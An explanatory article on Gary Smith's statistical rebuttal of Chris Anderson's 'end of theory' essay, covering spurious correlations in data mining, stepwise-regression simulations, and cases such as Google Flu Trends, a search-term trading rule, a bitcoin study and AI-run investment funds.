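# Gary Smith's rebuttal of Chris Anderson's "end of theory" claim

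## Anderson's 2008 essay and Smith's answers to it

In June 2008 Chris Anderson, then editor-in-chief of the technology magazine *Wired*, argued that very large collections of data had made scientific theories unnecessary because computers could find the patterns, and the patterns would be enough. Gary Smith, an emeritus professor of economics at Pomona College who wrote *The AI Delusion* (2018), holds that most patterns found this way are coincidences, and has quoted Anderson to represent the opposite view in articles from 2019 to 2026. The dispute is primarily about statistics, but it also involves artificial intelligence because Smith thinks current AI systems work on Anderson's principle.

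A correlation is a tendency of two things to vary together. Causation means that one of them brings about the other. *The End of Theory?*, a blog post published by Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) three days after Anderson's essay, illustrates the difference. Suppose that people who eat spinach have stronger muscles. Spinach may build muscle, or some illness may both weaken people and put them off spinach. If illness is the explanation, a campaign to make everyone eat more spinach would do no good and might do harm. The correlation is real in both cases. Smith worries most about a third possibility, that the correlation is an accident of the particular people surveyed and will disappear in the next survey.

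### Anderson's case

*The End of Theory* (Anderson, 2008) begins with the statistician George Box's maxim that all models are wrong but some are useful. A model here is any simplified account of how something works, from an equation for the cosmos to a theory of human behaviour. Anderson argued that scientists had put up with wrong models because they had no alternative, but that companies like Google now had one. These companies held so much data, measured in petabytes (thousands of terabytes), that they could analyse it mathematically first and work out the context later.

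Anderson's first examples came from Google. Its search engine ranked pages by the statistics of incoming links, and nobody at the company had to know why one page was better than another. Its software translated between languages without "knowing" them, and Anderson thought it could turn Klingon into Farsi as easily as French into German, given equally large bodies of text. Google matched advertisements to pages in a similar way, and came to dominate advertising without pretending to know anything about the culture of the business. Anderson then extended the point to the study of people in general. With enough measurement, he argued, one can track what people do and skip the explanations that linguists, sociologists and psychologists try to give.

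Anderson's main target was science. Scientists learn to distrust a correlation until they understand the mechanism behind it, so they form a hypothesis, build a model and test it. Anderson objects that the models keep turning out to be wrong. In his account, Newton's physics was a crude approximation that fails at the atomic level, and quantum mechanics is a better picture but no doubt a caricature too. Physicists' later attempts at a grand unified theory have become speculative, because the experiments that could refute them need energies that are too high and accelerators that are too expensive. He sees the same problem in biology. The dominant and recessive genes taught in school are an even greater simplification than Newton's laws, and the more biologists learn, the further they get from a model that could explain what they see.

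Anderson argued that with petabytes of data, "correlation is enough." He wrote that researchers could stop looking for models, put the numbers into the largest computing clusters in existence, and let statistical algorithms find patterns that science could not.

Anderson's best practical example was the geneticist J. Craig Venter, who began sequencing the DNA of much of the ocean in 2003 and of the air in 2005. Venter started with a sample of water containing the mixed DNA of everything in it, rather than with an organism as a traditional biologist would, and had computers compare the sequences with those already on file. A sequence unlike any other in the database had to come from a new species. Venter found thousands of new species this way, but could say almost nothing about what they looked like, how they lived, or even what the rest of their genomes contained. If a new sequence resembled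 that of a familiar organism, he could guess that the two converted sunlight into energy in a similar way, but little more. Anderson nevertheless judged that Venter had advanced biology more than anyone else of his generation.

### A modest claim and a strong one

Anderson makes two claims in the essay without distinguishing them. The modest one is that people can usefully predict, sort and discover things they can't explain. He also makes the much stronger claim that forming and testing hypotheses is an obsolete way of doing science.

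Nearly all of Anderson's evidence supports the modest claim, which hardly anyone disputed. KMWorld's *Approximately causal* notes that most of the essay's examples, which include Google search, were not controversial. The passage on physics counts against the strong claim, since Anderson complains there of a shortage of data. As the Princeton post points out, physicists with more data would have more useful theories. Venter's catalogue is a real discovery made without a model of the organisms in it, but it leaves biologists with thousands of new things to explain.

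Anderson backed away from the strong claim soon after publication. In a radio interview with Brooke Gladstone, WNYC Studios' *Search and Destroy*, Anderson admitted that magazine editors "sometimes pump up our headlines", offered to delete the word "obsolete", and described massive data as an additional scientific tool, comparable to a microscope or a telescope. Anderson still maintained that a correlation is enough at the moment of its discovery and lets people act where they lack knowledge, but added, "Theory some day will follow." Most of this position is compatible with how science already works.

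According to the essay, Peter Norvig, then Google's research director, had updated Box's maxim in a conference talk that March: "All models are wrong, and increasingly you can succeed without them." In *All we want are the facts, ma'am*, Norvig writes, "That's a silly statement, I didn't say it, and I disagree with it." *Wired*'s fact-checkers had asked him beforehand about a similar wording. He replied with Box's original maxim and explained that his point was that if the model is going to be wrong anyway, one might as well let a computer learn it quickly from data and save a person the labour of deriving it. *Wired* printed the new maxim anyway. Norvig recalls that when he asked Anderson about the essay later that summer, Anderson said, "I was going for a reaction."

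Norvig's correction addresses what Google was actually doing as well as the misquotation. A model that a computer learns from data is still a model, and it rests on theory even when nobody has written the theory down. Norvig's simplest example is a coin that lands heads 513 times in 1,000 flips. Anyone who predicts about 50 percent heads from now on is assuming that the future will resemble the past and that the price of gold does not affect the coin. A spelling corrector learns from text and needs no linguist to write its rules, but its designers assume that the words around a word help to predict it, that word frequencies stay stable over time, and that small errors are more common than large ones. Search arguably rests on theory too, because whoever decided to count incoming links had some idea of why people link to things.

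Norvig rejects the strong claim but accepts a technical version of the modest one, and he credits Anderson with spotting an important change. In messy domains, especially those that involve people, there may be no equation as short as Newton's F = ma. If the data are dense enough, it can then make sense to predict a new case from the most similar old ones instead of fitting a simple formula.

### The first critics

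Other researchers objected within days. Fernando Pereira, who works on machine learning, replied that statistical algorithms themselves contain assumptions, and that the methods of computational biology Anderson admired depend on models of the genome and of evolutionary relationships. Those models restrict which hypotheses the computer considers. Without such restrictions, Pereira wrote in a reply quoted in Cosma Shalizi's blog post *Chris Anderson* (2008), the number crunching "will just memorize the experimental data". Shalizi, a statistician, added that experimental particle physics already handled petabytes routinely, and that its example suggests theory becomes more important as data grow. Sean Carroll's *What Good is a Theory?* (2008) reported that the Large Hadron Collider would produce about 10 petabytes a second and store about 15 a year, so physicists must decide very quickly which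 events to keep. Carroll's main objection was about the purpose of science. Kepler found three regularities in Tycho Brahe's records of the planets, but nobody could claim to understand what was going on until Newton derived all three, and much else, from the laws of motion and gravitation. The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci was ruder, and opened *The end of theory in science?* (2009) by recommending to Anderson Wittgenstein's advice to keep silent about what one cannot speak of.

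Others had already made the case for theory by the time Smith took up the subject, but they had said much less about coincidence. Pereira mentions it in half a sentence. According to the Princeton post, enough data can rule out chance, and the lasting difficulty is knowing which kind of causation is at work. Enough data can rule out chance for a single correlation chosen in advance and checked in more and more people, but Smith's argument, which he calls the paradox of big data, is about what happens when the number of things compared grows as well.

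### Smith's replies

Smith calls the approach Anderson recommends "data mining," meaning searching data for patterns without a hypothesis fixed in advance. Others use the term more broadly (Shalizi taught a university course under that title), but Smith's sense is the relevant one here.

Smith uses heart attacks to illustrate the difference between testing a theory and mining data. Doctors knew that blood clots can trigger heart attacks and that aspirin inhibits clotting, so in the 1980s researchers ran a five-year trial on 22,000 doctors. Half took an aspirin every other day and half took a placebo. The placebo group had more than three times as many fatal heart attacks. A data miner would instead collect 1,000 personal characteristics of 10,000 people who had heart attacks and 10,000 who did not, and have a computer look for differences. The computer might find that the victims were fonder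 of apples or more often had green eyes.

The miner would probably call such a finding statistically significant. By convention, a result is significant if luck alone would produce one at least as strong less than 5 percent of the time. Norvig's 513 heads do not qualify, because a fair coin gives a count at least that far from 500 in about 43 percent of such runs, but 532 heads would. The cutoff makes sense for one question chosen beforehand, but a miner who searches through 1,000 characteristics is asking 1,000 questions.

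A standard safeguard in data mining is to hold back some of the data. Data miners might search half of the patients for patterns, find that green eyes go with heart attacks, and then check whether the same is true in the other half, called the holdout data. Smith agrees that this check is valuable but says it is not sufficient, because a long enough search will turn up coincidences that hold in both halves.

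Anderson's essay serves Smith as the standard statement of the view under attack. Smith quotes it in at least these places:

- **2019, *Skeptic* magazine.** Smith's *Duped by Data Mining* takes the essay's closing claim that "correlation supersedes causation", and sets beside it a 2015 article in *The Economist* that praised economists who let computers spot the patterns.
- **2020, the journal *SN Applied Sciences*.** Smith quotes the "Correlation is enough" passage and answers it with computer simulations.
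- **June 2024, *Fast Company*, with Jeffrey Funk.** Fast Company's *Why AI can't replace science* has the same passage, followed by a 2023 prediction from Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, that AI can rewrite the scientific process.
- **April 2025, the online publication *Mind Matters*.** In Mind Matters' *Machine Learning Algos Often Fail* (2025), Smith joins the closing claim to an earlier line about numbers speaking for themselves, which in the original concerns human behaviour.
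- **January 2026, *Mind Matters* again.** Mind Matters' *The Core Problem with Large Language Models* returns to the closing claim and extends the argument to large language models, systems trained first to predict text.

In the four articles from 2020 onward, Smith does not mention the radio interview or Norvig's correction. He answers the strong claim in the essay as *Wired* printed it.

*Wired* itself published an opinion piece by Smith in January 2019. The piece, which MacSurfer reproduces, does not name Anderson but again argues that good research begins with a clear idea of what one expects to find, while data mining "just looks for patterns and inevitably finds some".

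Smith criticizes the same idea in his books. In the January 2026 article, he presents four of them, all from Oxford University Press, as one long argument that AI systems based on data mining are unreliable: *The AI Delusion*, *The 9 Pitfalls of Data Science* (2019) and *The Phantom Pattern Problem* (2020), both written with the statistician Jay Cordes, and *Distrust* (2023). *Putting Data Before Theory*, a chapter of *The 9 Pitfalls of Data Science*, describes data mining as "noise discovery". In *Correlation isn't good enough*, a review of *The Phantom Pattern Problem*, Cabrera says a central target of the book is the idea that data-driven methods will replace hypothesis-driven ones. Cabrera illustrates that idea with a line from Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Kenneth Cukier's 2013 book on big data, not with Anderson.

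Frank Cabrera's review also shows how much Smith concedes. Smith and Cordes require that a pattern have a correct causal explanation, but not that anyone know it before using the pattern. They would discard a correlation for which nobody can think of a plausible explanation. Google's ranking of pages by their links would easily pass that test, so Smith and Anderson are closer on the modest claim than their language suggests.

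Smith and Funk write in Fast Company that the core of AI is data mining, "as Anderson noted". So Smith also accepts Anderson's description of the machines as searching for patterns without theory, and disagrees only about whether such a search can be trusted. Pereira and Norvig had rejected that description. If they are right that the algorithms that work do so because of their designers' assumptions, then an argument against searching without theory may be sound and still not apply to many of the systems Smith means it to cover.

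## Why searching more variables finds more coincidences

Smith's statistical argument starts from a joke by the physicist Richard Feynman. Feynman told a lecture audience how amazing it was that, of the millions of licence plates in the state, he had seen ARW 357 in the parking lot on his way in. The chance of seeing that particular plate was tiny, but he would have seen some plate regardless, and nobody had named ARW 357 beforehand.

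Smith calls the mistake the Feynman trap. His 2019 *Wired* article, quoted in Memex's *The Feynman trap* (2019), has a different version of the story and equates the trap with data mining itself. Feynman's own point was narrower. According to Goodstein, in *Richard P. Feynman, Teacher*, he used the joke to explain why one must not verify an idea with the same data that suggested it. Under that rule, a scientist may find an idea anywhere, including by searching a database, but has to test it on different data. Smith treats the search itself as the mistake, and much of the disagreement about his argument stems from this difference.

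### Patterns that are bound to appear

A run of ten heads or ten tails looks remarkable because ten flips of a fair coin produce one only about twice in 1,000 tries. The probability of a run of ten or more is 0.087 in 100 flips and 0.623 in 1,000 flips, and in 10,000 flips it is practically 1. Smith (2020) gives these figures in *The paradox of big data* and points out that an observer might notice other patterns that look just as odd, such as strict alternation or two heads and a tail repeated over and over. Some improbable pattern is therefore inevitable in a long enough record.

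The longest run to expect from chance grows slowly with the number of flips. The longest run that is more likely than not to appear is 10 in 1,000 flips and 20 in a million. Anyone who knows how many flips there were can therefore tell that a run of 40 needs explaining.

Smith also draws support from *The Deluge of Spurious Correlations in Big Data* (2016), in which the computer scientist Calude and the mathematician Longo set out to refute Anderson with theorems. They mainly use Ramsey theory, which studies how large a collection must be before some kind of order becomes unavoidable. In the string 01100110, no digit occupies three evenly spaced positions. Adding a ninth digit, either 0 or 1, creates such a pattern, and all 512 strings of nine binary digits contain one. Similarly, any group of six people includes three who all know one another or three who are all strangers. The general theorems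 guarantee patterns of any chosen size in every large enough data set, including one produced by throwing dice.

This proves that a regularity in a huge database is not, by itself, evidence of anything. A particular regularity may still be real, since a database can contain both guaranteed patterns and real ones. The guarantee also requires an enormous amount of data. *The Biological Consequences of the Computational World* (2017), which restates the theorem informally, calls the required number "huge". Smith's coin flips are a better guide for databases of ordinary size.

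Calude and Longo go further and conclude that the overwhelming majority of correlations are spurious. They call a correlation spurious if it appears in a randomly generated database, and show that almost all long strings of digits are random, meaning that no computer program much shorter than the string can produce it. They count all possible strings equally, as if coin flips had generated the world's records. Hamzi, Clausel and colleagues (2026) point out in *Time Series Correlations and Kolmogorov Complexity* that real measurements are far more orderly. This order makes coincidences more common, because two unrelated quantities that both rise steadily will correlate strongly. In simulations by Hamzi and colleagues, false correlations were far more frequent between smooth series than between jagged ones.

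Pawliuk and Waddell (2017), in *Using Ramsey theory to measure unavoidable spurious correlations in Big Data*, use the guarantee as a baseline. In a large group, at least about a quarter of all possible trios must be mutual acquaintances or mutual strangers, so they treat only an excess over that minimum as potentially meaningful. Even an excess needs a second comparison, because random data also exceed the minimum when pairs of acquaintances are much rarer or much more common than pairs of strangers. Calude and Longo would probably not object, since they write that they accept data mining and oppose only letting it replace science.

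### A million random variables

Smith's paradox of big data is that data mining is most tempting when there are many variables to search, which is also when its discoveries are most likely to be coincidences.

Smith and Funk's 2024 article in Fast Company has the most striking example. Take a million variables, each nothing but random numbers, and compute the correlation between every pair. There are 1,000,000 × 999,999 / 2 pairs, or about 5 × 10¹¹. At the usual cutoff of 0.05, one pair in 20 looks significant by luck, which makes 25 billion false discoveries. Now retest those on fresh random numbers, and one in 20 passes again. After the first test and five retests, the expected number of survivors is

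5 × 10¹¹ × 0.05⁶ ≈ 7,800.

The arithmetic is right, but the test is lenient. It counts a pair as a survivor even if the correlation was positive in one round and negative in the next. Requiring the same direction every time would leave about 240 pairs. Even with the lenient test, three more rounds would leave about one.

The Bonferroni correction, a standard statistical remedy, reduces false discoveries without any retests by dividing the cutoff by the number of tests. Here the cutoff becomes 0.05 divided by 5 × 10¹¹, or 10⁻¹³. The expected number of false discoveries across all the tests is then 0.05, or one for every 20 searches of a million variables.

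A stricter cutoff also misses more relationships that are weak but real. With 1,000 observations, the usual cutoff accepts correlations stronger than about 0.06, while the strict one accepts only those stronger than about 0.23. A real correlation of 0.1 would pass the usual test nearly nine times in ten and the strict test almost never. A researcher would need about 5,500 observations to have an even chance of detecting it with the strict test, compared with about 400 for the usual one. This is a serious problem in medicine or economics, where many real effects are weak and observations are expensive, but much less so for a company with records of millions of customers.

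How fast the problem grows depends on what one searches for. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of variables, but the observations needed to compensate rise only with the logarithm of the number of tests. Half a trillion tests therefore require about 14 times as much data as one test. The number of larger combinations grows much faster. Smith (2018), in *Step away from stepwise*, calculates that there are 19.4 trillion ways to choose up to 10 variables from 100, and 2.66 × 10²³ ways to choose them from 1,000. If combinations may be of any size, their number grows exponentially, doubling with each extra variable, and the data needed to correct for this rise in proportion to the number of variables.

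According to the summary of Smith's January 2026 article in Mind Matters, more data "exponentially" increases the number of coincidental patterns, so the probability of a useful one approaches zero. "Exponentially" is accurate for an unrestricted search through combinations of variables, but not for a search through pairs. The conclusion also depends on how many useful relationships there are to find. In 2018 Smith wrote that if the set of true relationships is fixed, more data must raise the ratio of meaningless relationships to true ones. By 2026 he was asserting in Mind Matters that the number of useful relationships "is limited". That is plausible when someone adds green eyes and fondness for apples to a study of heart attacks, but less so when someone adds blood pressure.

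### Smith's simulations

In the 2020 paper, Smith tests the argument on artificial data, where the right answer is known. Each simulation generated random values for up to 1,000 candidate variables. Five of these, the true variables, determined an outcome together with random noise. The rest were nuisance variables with no effect on it. Smith used half the observations to build a model and the other half to test its predictions. He ran 100,000 simulations for each setting.

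The models were built by stepwise regression. The computer starts with an empty equation, adds the most statistically significant candidate variable, and repeats this until no remaining candidate has a p-value below 0.05. The method is attractive because it is fast. Picking 10 variables out of 100 this way takes 955 regressions instead of trillions.

Smith first left the true variables out, so that there was nothing to find. With 100 candidates and 100 observations, the procedure still chose 6.63 variables on average, and the model's predictions had a correlation of 0.549 with the outcomes used to fit it. On the other half of the data the average correlation was zero. More observations shrink the illusion: with 1,000 of them the correlation in the fitted data falls to 0.164. (The paper's text says 1.000 here, but its own table gives that figure for 1,000 *variables* and 100 observations.)

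Smith then put the five true variables among the candidates. These are the average correlations between predicted and actual outcomes in the half of the data not used for fitting, with the make-up of the 100-candidate models in the last column:

| Observations used for fitting | 5 candidates, all true | 100 candidates | 1,000 candidates | Nuisance share of chosen variables, 100 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
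| 50 | 0.509 | 0.280 | 0.097 | 78% |
| 100 | 0.606 | 0.478 | 0.245 | 60% |
| 500 | 0.642 | 0.618 | 0.400 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 0.645 | 0.632 | 0.503 | 49% |

Adding nuisance variables lowers the correlation at every sample size, as Smith argues, while adding observations raises it just as consistently. With 100 candidate variables, the correlation rises from 0.280 to 0.632 as observations are added, almost matching the 0.645 the procedure achieves with no nuisance variables. "Big data" can mean more variables or more observations, and Smith's paradox is about having more variables.

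The last row is a problem for both sides. Nearly half the variables in that model are useless, so anyone who read it as a list of causes would be badly misled. Yet it predicts about as well as a model that contains only true variables, because with 1,000 observations the estimated effects of the useless variables are close to zero and add little error.

Even the poor choice results largely from the cutoff. Testing 95 nuisance variables at a cutoff of 0.05 should let in about 4.75 of them by chance, and the models with 1,000 observations contain about 4.8. Lowering the cutoff to 0.0005 would let in about one nuisance variable in every 20 models. With 1,000 observations, nearly all the true variables would still get in because their effects in these simulations are strong enough, but with 100 observations many would not.

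Smith's subtler complaint is that nuisance variables may take the place of true ones, which he calls crowding out. Later tests can expose the nuisance variables but won't bring back the true ones that were lost. With 100 observations and 100 candidates, at least one true variable was missing from 50.2 percent of the models. Most of the losses at this sample size happen because the sample is too small to detect the weaker effects. Even with no nuisance variables, the procedure picks only 4.50 of the five true variables on average, and adding 95 nuisance variables lowers that average to about 4.3. In the similar simulations of 2018, a true variable was missing 40 percent of the time with just five nuisance variables.

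Crowding out becomes severe when there are far more variables than observations. With 1,000 candidate variables, only about three of the five true variables remain when there are 100 observations, compared with practically all five when there are 1,000 observations.

These simulations are artificial in ways that could overstate or understate the problem in real data. Smith made all the candidate variables independent of one another, so none could usefully stand in for another. In real data, years of education might help to predict a household's spending because education is related to income, even if it has no direct effect. However, the 2020 variables have no trends. In 2018 Smith also simulated variables that drift, where each value is the previous one plus a random step. With 100 candidates, the typical prediction error on new data was 24.9 without drift and 71.9 with it, although the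 errors in the fitted data were similar (16.0 and 18.2). Smith's warning therefore applies most strongly to economic and financial histories, which often drift and which nobody can rerun.

### Testing on data held back

Smith argues that testing patterns on holdout data is a weak safeguard against coincidence. Among purely random variables, one correlation in 20 is statistically significant in the first half of the data, and one in 400 is significant in both halves. A data miner whose pattern fails the second test can also go back and look for another.

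Whole models can also pass a test on held-back data by chance. In 2018 Smith ran a million simulations with 100 nuisance variables and no true ones, so every model was worthless. In 2 percent of the simulations, the model's error was smaller on the held-back data than on the data used to build it. In 8 percent, the error on the held-back data was within a tenth of the error on the original data.

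But a miner who keeps going back to the holdout makes it part of the search, and the check fails because of this repeated use. If the miner settles on a single pattern and tests it once, a coincidence has a 1 in 20 chance of passing, or 1 in 40 if it must also point the same way. If the miner tests 1,000 patterns on the second half, the miner can divide the cutoff by 1,000. Data collected after the pattern has been written down are better still, because nobody can have seen them beforehand. This is all that Feynman's rule requires. The rule is also compatible with a common response to Smith, that one correlation among many may suggest a theory worth testing. Conversable Economist's *Sounding an Alarm on Data Mining* (2020) calls this response "true enough in some sense."

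Gary Smith accepts part of this and agrees that repeating an experiment will eventually expose a false pattern. But he objects that in practice there is often too little data for repeated tests, and researchers have little incentive to replicate anything. Some statisticians criticize random data splitting more strongly than he does. Paul Smith (2025), in *Some critiques of data-splitting and the stepwise procedure*, quotes Ewout Steyerberg's view that data splitting should be abolished for validating prediction models. The title of Steyerberg's article calls the practice a waste. Paul Smith adds that tests on another group's data are rarely possible. A common alternative is cross-validation, which rotates the held-back portion so that every observation is used for both fitting and testing. It works only if the variables are chosen from scratch in each rotation, because otherwise the held-back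 cases have already influenced the model.

### Alternatives to stepwise selection

Researchers do use stepwise regression, the method Smith criticizes. He cites a survey of three ecology and behaviour journals in which 57 percent of the 2004 papers reporting multiple regressions used it, and MSNI Stats Tips' *The Perils of Stepwise Regression* describes it as still common in the analysis of clinical data. But it has had a bad reputation among statisticians for decades, and in 1995 one educational psychology journal told authors not to submit papers that used it.

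Its basic weakness is that it either keeps a variable in full or drops it. A nuisance variable that slips under the cutoff keeps its full estimated effect, while a true variable that just misses gets none. Penalised regression avoids this by shrinking all the estimated effects toward zero. Ridge regression keeps every variable at reduced strength, and the lasso shrinks some effects to exactly zero. The computer now usually sets the amount of shrinkage by cross-validation, so predictive success on held-back cases replaces the 0.05 cutoff.

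Smith knows these methods and is fairly friendly to them. In 2018 he noted good results from two other automatic techniques, one of which repeatedly discards the least useful variables and checks the result by cross-validation. He prefers Bayesian regression, in which the researcher states in advance how large each effect is likely to be and then uses the data to revise that estimate. He points out that ridge regression amounts to a Bayesian analysis that assumes every effect is likely to be near zero, and he doubts that an expert who had picked the variables for good reasons would expect that. His objection is strong when an expert has picked the variables, but expecting little from each variable is quite sensible when there are 1,000 unsorted candidates, most of them probably useless.

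Smith writes in the 2020 paper that his results "were not due to the use of stepwise regression" but to data mining in general. His simulations can't establish that, because they all used stepwise regression with the same 0.05 cutoff. Any method will find coincidences if it searches enough variables with too few observations, but how much those coincidences damage its predictions depends on the method.

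## The failed predictions Smith offers as evidence

Smith's simulations show that searching artificial data can go wrong, and he cites real cases as evidence that this also happens in practice. He gathered many of them in *Data mining fool's gold* (Smith, 2020), where he concedes that data mining "sometimes discovers useful relationships", and he has kept using them since. Some of his details don't match the original studies, and several of the predictions failed for reasons other than coincidence.

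### Google Flu Trends

Google Flu Trends used Google searches to estimate the share of US doctor visits that were for flu-like illness. Its estimates were a day old, while the official ones from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) took a week or more. Google's engineers compared 50 million search queries with past CDC figures and kept the 45 that matched best. In *Big Data*, Harford (2014) called the system "theory-free" and linked its early success to the appeal of claims like Anderson's.

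In the *Wired* piece that MacSurfer reproduces, Smith writes that Google created Google Flu Trends in 2011 and that it overestimated flu in 100 of the next 108 weeks, by an average of nearly 100 percent. The launch date is wrong. Google published estimates from September 2008 to August 2015, according to *Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends* (Kandula and Shaman, 2019). The 108 weeks began in August 2011, almost three years after the launch, and the figure of nearly 100 percent seems to be the error for one winter, 2012–13, rather than the average.

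Google had also replaced the model by then. *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States* (Cook, Conrad and colleagues, 2011) describes a new American version from September 2009, which Google developed with data from the start of the swine flu pandemic. The famous run of errors therefore came from a later model, not the original 45-query model.

The original model had failed too. It had only 1,152 data points to match against those 50 million queries, so false matches were very likely. The engineers threw out some queries, such as those about high school basketball, that tracked flu only because both peak in winter. The model still missed the 2009 pandemic, which arrived out of season. But basketball and flu are linked by the time of year rather than by coincidence, so the link would have lasted through any number of ordinary winters.

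Harford suggests that the later errors may have arisen because alarming news stories in December 2012 led healthy people to search for flu, or because Google changed people's searches when it began suggesting diagnoses for symptoms. The news stories came more than a year after the overestimates began. Google's changes fit the timing better, since it started recommending related searches in June 2011 and returning possible diagnoses in February 2012. Harford concludes that people who don't know what is behind a correlation can't know what might make it break down. This is a good argument for theory, but it differs from the paradox of big data, because people with flu really do search for flu and the errors arose when that relationship changed.

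Even so, the searches contained useful information. Kandula and Shaman compared Google's estimates with the provisional figures the CDC had at the time, judging both against the final figures. Google's mean squared error was about 2.5 times the CDC's in ordinary seasons and more than 30 times the CDC's in 2012–13. They then corrected Google's estimates using the previous three weeks of both series. This cut the error by 44 percent overall and by 80 percent in 2012–13, and made Google's estimates more accurate than the CDC's provisional figures. Adding the corrected estimates to the official data improved flu forecasts in every season and in all but two regions, which a set of pure coincidences would not have done.

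### The "debt" rule

Tobias Preis, Helen Susannah Moat and H. Eugene Stanley looked for a link between Google searches and the stock market. They tried 98 search terms on data from 2004 to 2011, according to Warwick Business School, where Preis worked. Their best rule compares one week's searches for "debt" with the average of the preceding weeks (three, in the version Smith describes). The investor bets against the Dow Jones Industrial Average for a week if searches have risen and buys it if they have fallen.

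InvestmentNews' *Can Google predict the market?* says the rule returned 326 percent from January 2004 to February 2011, compared with 16 percent for holding the Dow. Smith's annual figures in Mind Matters, 23.0 percent and 2.2 percent, agree with these totals. Smith reports that over the next seven years the rule returned 2.81 percent a year, while buying and holding returned 8.60 percent. Compounded, the total gains were 21 percent for the rule and 78 percent for buying and holding.

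Buy-and-hold is a poor benchmark for this rule because someone who bets against the market about half the time gains little when it rises. Even a good rule of this kind could trail the Dow in a strong market. But an investor who flipped a coin each week to choose a side could expect to earn roughly nothing, and the rule's 2.81 percent a year is not much better.

There were already good reasons to doubt the rule in 2013. In *Predicting financial markets with Google Trends and not so random keywords*, Challet and Bel Hadj Ayed (2013) point out that Preis and colleagues held back no data for testing and used keywords from newspapers published as late as 2011 to simulate trades in 2004. The t-statistic, which measures how far a term's average return was from zero relative to the uncertainty, was 2.3 for "debt" and 2.2 for "color". If all 98 terms were useless, about one would score 2.3 or higher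 by chance. When Challet and Bel Hadj Ayed tried a similar rule on the names of illnesses, classic cars and arcade games, "bone cancer" scored 2.4 and the game Moon Patrol scored 2.7.

Among Smith's main cases, the "debt" rule best fits his paradox, although Preis and colleagues did have a theory. *Searching Choices* explains that people gather information before they make decisions, so searches might foreshadow trades. The theory didn't help them avoid the paradox because it didn't specify which of the 98 terms should work.

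Other search terms may do better. Challet and Bel Hadj Ayed got more promising results from different keywords and assets in a preliminary test. *Revisiting the use of web search data for stock market movements* (Zhong and Raghib, 2019) reports a 499 percent return from 2008 to 2017 for a program that chose new terms for every trading decision. It favoured specific terms such as "Wells Fargo Bank", which stayed useful for less time than general ones. But both results, like the 326 percent return for "debt", come from simulated trading on past prices.

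### The bitcoin study

In 2018 the economists Yukun Liu and Aleh Tsyvinski compared bitcoin returns with hundreds of other variables, from exchange rates to the share prices of beer companies. By Smith's count, published in Mind Matters' *Computers Excel at Finding Temporary Patterns* (2020), 63 of the 810 relationships were statistically significant at a lenient 10 percent cutoff. Random numbers would have produced about 81.

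Smith presents this as a failure, but it is close to what the study concluded. In *Risks and Returns of Cryptocurrency* (2018), Liu and Tsyvinski found that cryptocurrencies had no exposure to most common stock market and macroeconomic factors, or to currencies and commodities. Some of those tests had a clear purpose. For example, if investors treated bitcoin as a substitute for gold, its price should have moved with gold's, and it didn't. Liu and Tsyvinski did report that past returns and investor attention predicted future returns, and that some industries' shares moved with bitcoin. They offered no explanation for the industry results.

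Smith and Owen Rosebeck retested the 63 significant relationships on data from the following 14 months. Seven remained significant in the same direction. Five of these used bitcoin returns to predict Google searches for "bitcoin", which makes sense because people look up a currency after its price moves. Only two of the other 58 remained significant, including a negative correlation with the shares of companies that make paperboard boxes. About three would have done so by chance at the same cutoff.

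A journal reviewer asked for a retest of the other 747 relationships too. Smith ridicules the request, but the retest would have provided a useful comparison. If those relationships had been significant in the new data as often as the 63, that would have shown that the original search had no success at picking out lasting ones.

Smith's case against the attention results is weaker. In *Torturing data to predict bitcoin prices* (Smith, 2023), he writes that seven of 14 correlations based on Google searches and three of seven based on Twitter posts had looked promising, but that all were useless the following year. But a year is a short test for such a volatile asset. Liu and Tsyvinski linked a one-standard-deviation rise in Twitter posts to a 2.5 percent higher return the next week, while the standard deviation of weekly returns was 16.6 percent. This implies a correlation of roughly 0.15,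 which, even if real, would be statistically significant in a year of weekly data less than a third of the time.

The published version, *Risks and Returns of Cryptocurrency* (Liu and Tsyvinski, 2021), kept the attention and past-return results and added measures of how many people use cryptocurrencies. Its abstract no longer mentions the industry results. The 2018 paper had called cryptocurrency radically different from traditional assets, but a later review by Borri, Liu and colleagues (2025), including Tsyvinski, finds important similarities as well as differences.

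### Funds run by AI

The investment funds are Smith's best evidence because he did not pick them for their results. Scientific American's *Don't Trust AI for Important Things Such As Investment Decisions* counts all publicly available AI-driven funds launched since October 2017, including those that had closed. Mind Matters' *Illusions* extends the results to the end of 2024. By then, all ten fully AI-run funds had done worse than the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, and five had closed. They returned an average of −1.50 percent a year, against 8.55 percent for the index. Of the 44 funds whose managers could override the AI, ten beat the index, but the group trailed it by an average of 5.31 percentage points a year. The earlier count had 11 funds in the first group and 43 in the second, so Smith seems to have reclassified one, but the results were similar.

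More recent evidence is less detailed. Zweig (2025), in *AI Caramba*, called the performance of AI-run funds "a mixed bag-to say the least". The Daily Upside's *AI-Powered ETFs Aren't Living Up to Investor Expectations* reports that most such funds have underperformed over five years and many have closed.

Human managers have also struggled to match the S&P 500. Fortune (2025) reported that keeping pace with it in 2025 largely meant owning little besides seven giant technology companies, and investors pulled about $1 trillion from actively managed stock funds that year. The index is also the wrong comparison for some of the AI funds, such as MIND, which was a global fund. Scientific American highlights MIND, which lost 12 percent before it closed in 2022 while the S&P 500 gained 65 percent.

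Smith blames the poor returns on the AI's inability to tell causation from coincidence. Yet a fund that picked S&P 500 stocks for meaningless reasons should, on average, roughly match the index before costs. Falling ten points a year behind needs another explanation, such as heavy trading costs or holdings that missed the technology boom. Competition could also have hurt returns, because when a program finds a real signal, other investors may find it too and trade on it until the profit disappears.

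AI also did better than human stock pickers in a Stanford study that Fortune (2025) covered. The program improved most portfolios by replacing holdings it rated poorly with index funds. When the researchers gave it full control, it put an average of 42 percent of the money into index funds, so part of its advantage came from picking fewer stocks.

### Satire, companies and algorithms

Some of Smith's examples are deliberate nonsense. He searched three years of Donald Trump's tweets, and according to results quoted by Conversable Economist, the S&P 500 would be 97 points higher two days after Trump used "president" unusually often. Pyongyang would be 4.65°F colder five days after a surge in his use of "wall", and a variable made of random numbers followed his use of "democrat". Mind Matters' *Studies Based On Data Mining Can Turn Out To Be Nonsense* reprints a passage in which Smith calls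 his paper on the tweets satirical. The example is a good demonstration, especially since his search used cross-validation, but nobody relied on it as a forecast.

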